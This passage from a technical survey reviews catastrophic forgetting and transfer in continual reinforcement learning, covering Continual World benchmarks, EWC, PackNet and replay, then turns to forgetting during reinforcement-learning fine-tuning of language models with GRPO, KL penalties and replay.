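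Wołczyk and colleagues attribute replay's poor transfer to the critic, which a replay method has to train on old tasks as well as the new one. When they added an EWC penalty to the critic, the agent did badly at every penalty strength they tried. A follow-up study, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022), supports this explanation. With only two tasks, about 31% of each batch would come from the new task on average, so old data crowds out new data much less, yet replaying the old task's data still harmed transfer.

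### What to carry over

Wołczyk and colleagues' 2022 study tested which parts of a SAC agent help when they carry over to a new task. The parts were the actor, the critic and the policy the agent uses for its first 10,000 steps on the new task. The study either kept each part from the previous task or started it afresh, and it covered all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks.

| Carried over to the second task | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
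|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Exploration policy | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |
| Critic, frozen except for its head | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

The gains from the three parts add up almost exactly, which surprised the researchers, and they could not explain it. The critic is the most useful part to inherit, but only as a starting point. Freezing its first two layers harmed transfer more than freezing its last two. Early layers in image networks usually learn general features that later tasks can reuse, so this result doesn't seem to fit the usual account of transfer.

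This also helps explain the replay result. A critic benefits from starting with its old weights, but it learns less well if it must also preserve what it learned on old tasks. The actor doesn't have this problem. At the end of each task, the researchers saved 10,000 states with the actor's outputs for them, then penalised the actor for departing from those outputs during later tasks. This behavioural cloning scored 0.83 on the 20-task sequence, against 0.09 for replaying everything, while storing only about 1% as much data. When they cloned the critic too, even weakly, the score on the ten-task sequence fell from 0.82 to 0.77.

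Changing how the agent explores also helped. At the start of a task, the agent can try all its old heads and explore with whichever earns the most reward, instead of acting at random. With this change, EWC's score on 20 tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and its forward transfer from −0.14 to 0.28, while PackNet's results hardly changed.

Combining an unconstrained critic, a cloned actor and this way of exploring gives a method called ClonEx-SAC. It reached 0.87 on the 20-task sequence, with forward transfer of 0.54. The researchers had estimated how much transfer to expect by taking, for each task, the best result from any single earlier task:

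$$RT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \max_{j<i} FT(j, i)$$

where $FT(j,i)$ is the transfer from task $j$ to task $i$ when the agent learns only those two. This came to 0.55, so ClonEx-SAC transferred about as much as an agent that always built on its single most useful earlier task. An agent that combined several earlier skills could in principle do better.

### Negative transfer

Learning one task can also make the next one harder, though Continual World contains few examples of this. Wołczyk and colleagues found an average transfer of 0.28 between pairs of tasks. The lowest was −0.28, for learning to push an object after learning to unplug a peg. Transfer depended much more on the task being learned than on the one before it. Average transfer was 0.59 when the second task was moving an object back towards the robot, and −0.05 when it was plain pushing.

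Forgetting can also cancel transfer. If task A helps with task C, an agent that remembers A should learn C at least as fast when it learns an unrelated task B in between. In sequences of this kind, learning B reduced the benefit of A, even for PackNet, which had forgotten nothing. Frozen weights preserve the old behaviour, but they don't guarantee that the agent will make good use of it when learning a new task.

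The small number of harmful pairs probably reflects the choice of tasks, since Wołczyk and colleagues selected related ones to study transfer. Hongjoon Ahn and colleagues reported in 2025 that negative transfer is common in continual reinforcement learning, and that several remedies for lost plasticity did not fix it. Their method, Reset & Distill, gives the agent fresh networks for every task, then trains a separate network to imitate the new policy and the old ones. It outperformed recent methods on long sequences of Meta-World tasks.

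Reset & Distill discards what the 2022 study recommends keeping. The two results are compatible, because an agent with fresh networks has a forward transfer of about zero by design. Resetting therefore helps when earlier training would have hurt, and hurts when earlier training would have given a forward transfer of 0.35. An agent that doesn't know which tasks are coming can't tell whether resetting will help.

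### Parking a car with three kinds of agent

Experiments on robot arms controlled by SAC are a narrow basis for general conclusions. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether some types of algorithm forget less than others. It compares PPO, SAC and Drama, an agent that learns a world model and trains a PPO policy inside it. Each agent learned to park a simulated car in perpendicular spaces, spaces angled at 25°, spaces angled at 50°, and parallel spaces, training for 500,000 steps on each kind.

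All three agents forgot, and PPO and Drama lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces as soon as the task changed. A model of how the car moves should be useful for every kind of space, but Drama's policy was still specific to one task and forgot just as PPO's did.

SAC retained perpendicular parking, the first task, until about step 1.25 million because its replay buffer still contained data from that task. The buffer held a million transitions, so a quarter of them came from the first task at that point, and none did by step 1.5 million.

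With the four tasks mixed at random, all three agents did about as well on each task as agents trained only on that task. The networks could therefore represent all four skills, and the order of training caused the loss in performance.

Another experiment combined EWC with PPO. Backward transfer, where negative values mean forgetting, was −0.90 without EWC and improved only to −0.76 with the best EWC setting. Raising EWC's strength $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting, but it halved the small benefit that training on earlier tasks gave on tasks not yet trained.

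Nolle and colleagues conclude that EWC is hard to tune, as others have found, but their parking study doesn't show that it can't work here. They tried regularization strengths between 0.5 and 10, while Wołczyk and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100,000 and chose 10,000. These values are not directly comparable because the right strength depends on how the Fisher information is computed, but the parking study's search was narrow.

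When the task order was reversed, agents that started with parallel parking later did worse on the angled and perpendicular spaces than agents that trained on those first. This may be negative transfer, in which an early task biases later learning. Parallel parking was also the hardest task, partly because the reward, designed for perpendicular parking, penalised a car for facing the opposite way from its target, even though a parallel space can be used in either direction. PPO's success rate on it levelled off at about 60% even with twice the training. PPO learned the task properly only after the researchers changed the reward and retuned the settings, so a continual-learning method alone would not have helped.

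### Remembering to be safe

A robot that keeps learning after deployment may also forget its safety rules. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, turn this into a constrained problem. While the agent maximises reward on the current task, two conditions must hold for every earlier task $\kappa$:

$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)} \ge V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)} - \epsilon, \qquad C_\pi^{(\kappa)} \le d^{(\kappa)}$$

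Under the first constraint, the current policy $\pi$ may earn at most $\epsilon$ less on an earlier task than the best policy found when the agent trained on that task. The second requires the current policy's expected safety cost $C$ to stay below a limit $d$ on both the earlier tasks and the current one.

In one of their tests, a simulated two-legged runner must move fast but stay below 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, the researchers remove a leg or restore it. In another, a robot arm works through Continual World tasks with a coffee mug in the scene and is penalised for tipping it over. The agents know when the task changes, and the limits apply on average, so the agents may occasionally exceed them.

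Coursey and colleagues found that staying within the safety limits conflicts with avoiding forgetting, and that existing methods generally fail to do both. For example, a runner with a missing leg may be too slow to reach the speed limit, so it wouldn't practice slowing down during training. A penalty such as EWC doesn't solve this by itself, because it preserves the old policy's behavior whether or not that behavior was safe. The researchers built two versions of EWC that take safety into account, but these only partly eased the conflict.

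### Whether to tell the agent which task it faces

PackNet, ClonEx-SAC and the EWC agents in Continual World all receive the identity of the current task. They use it to choose a head or a mask, or to decide when to save weights. In Continual World the agent needs some such information, because it cannot tell from the 12 numbers it observes whether it should push the object or pick it up. Researchers call methods task-aware if they receive this information and task-agnostic if they don't.

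An agent without task labels can work out the task from what happens when it acts. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an agent called 3RL (replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning). A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the latest 15 states, actions and rewards and passes it to SAC's actor and critic. The agent also replays old tasks, but some experiments reserve at least a fifth of each batch for the current one.

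3RL was tested on the ten Continual World tasks and on the first 20 tasks of Meta-World, with half as many steps per task as on Continual World. It beat all the other replay and fine-tuning agents, including those that received task labels. It also matched a version of itself that trained on all the tasks jointly, which no other agent did. Adding the recurrent network to SAC lowered performance on single tasks by 8.2% on average. It helped only when one network had to handle several tasks, and in those runs the gradients from different samples agreed more closely.

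Caccia and colleagues did not run EWC or PackNet, so 3RL beat only other ways of using replay. The agents in this test also learned only four of the ten Continual World tasks: using the hammer, closing the tap, pressing the handle and closing the window. The implementation keeps separate buffers for the current task and the old ones, so it uses the task boundary during training. Caccia and colleagues say that favouring recent data would have the same effect without using the boundary.

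Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable either, because studies have used different versions of Meta-World. Continual World used the first version, which had faults in its reward functions, as *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes. Caccia and colleagues used the second version, which has new rewards and about three times as many numbers in each observation. The SAC settings from Continual World did not work at all on the second version.

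### Tuning on the whole lifetime

Wołczyk and colleagues tuned each method by running the whole sequence many times and keeping the settings that gave the best final performance. This is common practice and gives each method a fair chance, but a robot that has to learn for years can't repeat those years eight times to find the best value of $\lambda$.

Golnaz Mesbahi, Martha White, Adam White and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that tuning an algorithm on its full lifetime, which they call lifetime tuning, is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning. They tested deep Q-networks and SAC in environments that change or never restart. They found that ordinary algorithms did as well as those designed for continual learning when every algorithm was tuned on its full lifetime, but worse when tuning was limited to a fraction of it. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide differences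 between algorithms that an experiment is meant to measure.

Caccia and colleagues found something similar in artificial tasks whose difficulty they could control. Across about 80,000 runs with randomly chosen settings, 3RL did better than the other methods in typical runs on problems with many dimensions. Among the best 10% of runs, no method stood out, and the settings mattered more than the method.

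In their parking study, Nolle and colleagues followed the stricter rule. They tuned their agents only on perpendicular parking and kept those settings for every other task, reasoning that future tasks are unknown. The agents' failure at parallel parking shows that the result then depends on which task comes first. This dependence makes methods harder to compare, but an agent in the real world would face it too.

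### Which rankings hold up

| Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training in sequence against mixing the tasks | Mixing avoids forgetting in every study, but PackNet and ClonEx-SAC beat joint training in Continual World |
| PackNet against EWC | PackNet wins in both Continual World studies, by about 0.2 |
| EWC against no protection | EWC wins easily on final performance in Continual World and slightly in parking, but lost four of the six Atari games in the CLEAR study |
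| Replay against other methods | Strong in the CLEAR study, temporary in parking, very poor in Continual World |
| Carrying networks over against resetting them | Carrying over wins in Continual World, while resetting wins on other Meta-World sequences |

The most reliable finding is that agents without protection against forgetting forget earlier tasks, whatever the algorithm. PackNet outperformed EWC by a large margin in two results, but both came from the same group and used the same ten tasks. PackNet also has to be told which task it faces.

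The results for EWC conflict mostly because performance was measured differently. The Atari comparison averaged reward over all of training, while the Continual World score measures performance after training ends. Replay's results vary more because the term covers different methods. Success depended on how much of each batch was new data, how long old data stayed in the buffer, and whether the agent used the old data to retrain its critic or only to copy its old behaviour.

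*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* concludes that no single benchmark is ideal, and that designing the sequence of tasks is the hardest part of building one. A new benchmark, *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026), extends the range of tasks with realistically simulated robots that follow lines, push objects and reach for targets. Some of its arm tasks copy the high-level control of Continual World, while others make the agent control the arm through its joint angles, so researchers can test whether methods rank the same under both kinds of control.

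## The same tools in the training of language models

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and learned everything by trial and error. A language model starts reinforcement learning with most of its abilities in place, because its developers have trained it to predict enormous amounts of text and, usually, to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning then improves particular skills, such as solving maths problems. The main danger is that this training damages abilities it never exercises.

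### The loop for a language model

The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model. In the version that *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) sets out, each round has these steps:

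1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a group of answers to each from the current model.
2. Give every answer a reward. For a maths problem, a program can check the result.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with PPO's clipping on the probability ratio of each token.
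5. Discard the answers and sample new ones from the updated model.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. When the model later gets six of eight right, a correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

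As in a game, the data come from the current policy and change as it improves. But two other causes of change are missing. GRPO has no critic and therefore no bootstrapped targets, and the prompts come from a fixed collection regardless of how the model answers them. An agent that fails in room one of the five-room game sees less of room five, but a model that fails at algebra still gets its share of geometry problems.

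### Many answers at once

Sampling many answers in parallel serves the same purpose as running parallel actors. In one setup, *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions per round, or 8,192 in total. Most of the variety comes from the number of questions, since answers to the same question resemble each other. The 16 answers mainly help estimate how hard the question is for the current model. Training stayed stable with eight updates per round, but with sixteen updates on smaller batches the model learned faster at first and then got worse.

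Large systems often generate answers while the learner is still training, so some answers come from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this, the training objective in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, includes truncated importance sampling similar to IMPALA's.

Parallel sampling protects only the abilities that the prompts exercise. If every prompt is a maths problem, sampling 8,192 answers does not protect translation, just as running 128 copies of an agent in room five does not protect its skill in room one. Olmo 3 extends its rewards from maths to general domains, which is a step towards joint training, but no set of prompts can cover everything a model learned from its pretraining text.

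### The KL penalty to a reference model

The original GRPO objective therefore has a second term, a penalty of $\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, estimates it from the sampled answers:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

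Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. If the current model assigns a token a probability of 0.4 and the original model assigned it 0.1, that token adds about 1.4 to the sum.

Like EWC, and unlike a trust region, this penalty keeps the same reference for the whole run. It limits changes to the model's outputs, as cloning does in CLEAR, instead of changes to its weights. EWC estimates its Fisher matrix on the old task, while this penalty compares the two models only on answers to the new prompts.

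The direction of the divergence also matters. CLEAR's cloning penalty grows without limit when the new policy abandons something the old one did. GRPO's penalty uses the opposite direction, so it mostly discourages answers that the original model would hardly ever have written, and does little to stop the model from abandoning a method it used before.

Developers who train on human preferences with PPO usually subtract the penalty from the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PPO's clipping therefore affects both the reward and the penalty, while GRPO's affects only the reward.

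Recent training recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that assists peer review, keeps it with a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. CatalyticMLLM keeps it because the model might otherwise lose language ability, drift from the required format or exploit the reward. Olmo 3 drops it, describing this as common practice and reporting that training stayed stable. *MiMo* (2025), on another reasoning model, gives much the same reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the reference model and the trained model didn't fit together in the memory of two GPUs. In an ablation in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the penalty had no noticeable effect on success during training.

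These reasons concern stability, memory and success on the trained task. They don't address whether the model keeps skills that its prompts never require, which a lasting anchor is supposed to protect.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without any KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end. Its models were trained from scratch, though, so they had no pretrained skills to lose. The penalty that prevented the collapse was a trust region that kept each update close to the model that had sampled the latest answers.

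### The NetHack study

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning without protection against forgetting can destroy what a network has learned comes from games. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, started with a network that had learned NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, by imitating 115 billion steps played by a rule-based program. The network scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level. The researchers then trained it further with a version of PPO.

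| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no further training | 5,218 |
| New network, reinforcement learning only | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning left the agent playing worse than a network that had never seen the game. The agent began by practising the first level, and those updates damaged what it knew about deeper levels before it could reach them. In the five-room game, an agent might start out playing perfectly in rooms two to five but poorly in room one. By the time it masters room one, it may have forgotten how to play the others.

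Kickstarting adds the KL divergence from the frozen pretrained policy to the current one, measured on the states that the current agent visits. This is close to the language-model penalty, but the divergence is in the opposite direction and the term fades slowly during training. Behavioural cloning applies the same divergence to stored states, here from the rule-based program's games. EWC reduced the damage, but the final network performed worse than the one it started from.

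Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off the bonus for random actions in the agents with retention methods, so part of those agents' lead may come from that. But they saw the same loss elsewhere, with different algorithms. A simulated robot arm had learned the last two stages of a four-stage task and then had to learn all four in order. With plain fine-tuning, it did no better than an arm that started from scratch, while with behavioural cloning it completed all four stages 80% of the time.

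Kickstarting failed completely on the robot task. The pretrained policy had never learned the first two stages, so the penalty made the agent imitate a policy that was useless there. In NetHack, kickstarting was also worse than cloning at preserving the ability to solve Sokoban puzzles. These puzzles appear deeper in the dungeon, so the agent's own games contained none early in training, and the penalty could not protect that skill. Similarly, a KL penalty that covers only a language model's maths answers does not directly protect skills that those answers don't use.

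### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model even without a penalty. This may explain why Olmo 3 and MiMo could train without the anchor penalty, even though unprotected fine-tuning can be so destructive.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO, with no KL term, to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters learned to do maths, answer science questions or use software tools, and a larger robot-control model learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new skill and older ones, such as answering common-sense questions, following instructions and programming. With reinforcement learning, the older skills hardly changed as the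 new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but weakened the older skills much more, especially when the new task was maths.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train to convergence. It first learned to label images of digits and clothing, then trained on the digits alone, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The KL divergence from the original network to the new one, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The change in the parameters, weighted by the old task's Fisher information as in EWC, explained 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

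Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, a different correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Of the policies that are always right, the one closest to the original gives the two correct answers in their old proportion, 86% and 14%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.36. If the supervised examples all use the rarer answer, training pushes the model towards giving that answer every time, which has a divergence of 2.3. Sampling the training answers from the model itself favours the first outcome, because the model is then trained mostly on answers it already gives.

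Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards of 0 and 1 under simplifying conditions. The proof uses the divergence from the new policy to the original, but their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the original to the new one. The difference is small in the digit experiment, where the divergence used in the proof still explained 93% of the forgetting.

Two further experiments support the idea that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. In the digit task, supervised training on the closest fully correct answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, an algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, whereas one that learned from both good and bad answers written by others behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Learning from mistakes therefore doesn't seem to be the main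 protection against forgetting.

Later work supports the comparison better than it supports the KL law. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-learning run reduces forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was only 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate on one dataset and often negative on another, though each estimate uses only six data points.

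*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the circuits inside a 3-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's earlier abilities, but the model also learned the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning may therefore seem to cause less forgetting partly because it teaches the new task more slowly, although Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at equal scores on the new task.

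A model has to change its answers on a new task to learn it, so the divergence on that task reflects both learning and damage. The measure proposed by Sanati and colleagues is meant to avoid mixing the two.

On-policy data can't be enough in general to prevent forgetting, because the NetHack agent also learned from its own play and still lost its skills. Much of the difference may come from how the inputs are chosen. When a model answers separate questions, its mistakes don't affect which questions it gets next, but a NetHack agent that plays badly stops reaching the deeper levels, so its next updates come from the first level again. The NetHack network was also far smaller, and no experiment has separated these possible causes. Still, the comparison suggests that evidence from single questions may not apply to language models that act as agents over many steps.

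### Replay of earlier answers

GRPO normally discards each answer after one round of training, although generating answers takes most of its compute. Researchers have therefore brought back the replay buffer. Zhang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model normally for 400 steps, then sampled 64 answers per question from the trained model and stored the correct ones. They then restarted from the original model and added two stored answers to the 16 new ones for each question.

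The stored answers help most on questions where the model always fails. If all 16 new answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. Adding two correct stored answers gives each of those an advantage of 2.8 and each wrong answer −0.35, so the model learns a solution it could not find on its own.

The model with replay scored 39.9% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary run. It scored 22.3% compared with 19.8% on AIME 2025, and 82.2% compared with 77.0% on AMC 2023. The AIME gains are small for a test of 30 problems. The model with replay reached the ordinary run's best AIME 2024 score at step 135 instead of step 380, but that count excludes the 400 steps that produced the stored answers. Replaying wrong answers as well gave no further improvement.

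A replay buffer filled during the same training run can keep answers only briefly. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete any answer older than ten training steps, because a language model's policy changes quickly and old answers can destabilise it. By comparison, a transition in the deep Q-network's buffer stayed available for 250,000 updates. The team also keeps every new answer in the batch and adds stored ones, mainly those with large advantages, such as the only correct answer in a group.

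| Model size | GRPO | Old and new answers drawn from one pool | New answers kept, old ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

These are average accuracies on five sets of maths problems. The simple pool scored below ordinary GRPO at the two larger sizes, which is consistent with the finding in CLEAR that an agent needs a guaranteed share of fresh data. The largest model's gain of 1.66 points is smaller than the 2.25-point spread between its training runs, so the evidence is weak.

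The other way to handle old answers is an importance-sampling correction. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) applies one to recent answers from a first-in-first-out buffer and also keeps the KL penalty to the reference model.

All three methods use replay for Lin's original purpose, to learn more from experience that is hard to collect, and they store answers only to the training problems. Protecting other abilities would require rehearsal in Robins's sense. Language models are unusually well suited to this because they can generate their own samples of what they learned in pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning, and that a KL penalty on the replayed text works better than training the model to predict it again.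 Like the behavioural cloning that preserved Sokoban in NetHack, this penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes in old situations, not only in new ones.

### Agents that work without resets

Language models increasingly work as agents that handle one task after another in the same session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects them, using sessions of up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or up to 40 software problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The conversation and the agent's files carried over from task to task, but the weights stayed fixed. This isn't continual learning by Sutton's standard, though earlier tasks can still help or harm later ones.

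Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their scores on separate tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three used 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task. The agents sometimes reused knowledge sensibly, but they also reused mistakes. For example, one agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and the limit carried over to later tasks. Across the three models, runs with scripts of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. Giving the agents room for a million tokens of history made all three worse on the software tasks.

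Froger and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model for such sessions. Their method, sequential reinforcement learning (Seq-RL), starts each training run from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and continues it eight times over the next six tasks. An update uses 256 of these continuations, some from a model up to 16 updates old. The reward for task $i$ also depends on the tasks after it:

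$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15 \times \text{average of } r_{i+1}, \dots, r_6$$

If the first task succeeds with $r_1 = 1$ and the next five average 0.4, the first task's reward is 0.91. The last task's reward is $r_6$. The model therefore has some reason to leave its files in a useful state.

Like the starting positions in the Memento experiment, the saved sessions let the agent train in situations it would otherwise reach late or never. Training used only personal-assistant tasks, and the table shows the share of software problems each version solved afterwards.

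| Training | Separate sessions | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a saved session | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no saved session | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Seq-RL (six tasks after a saved session) | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not help in long sessions. Seq-RL cut the loss of accuracy from 20.2 points to 6.0, but training on single tasks after a saved session cut it to 6.3, so most of the gain came from practising with a long history rather than from practising tasks in sequence. The agent trained with Seq-RL also used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than the one trained on single tasks after a saved session. The reward for later tasks gave a small improvement in every test, but the differences were within the margin of error.
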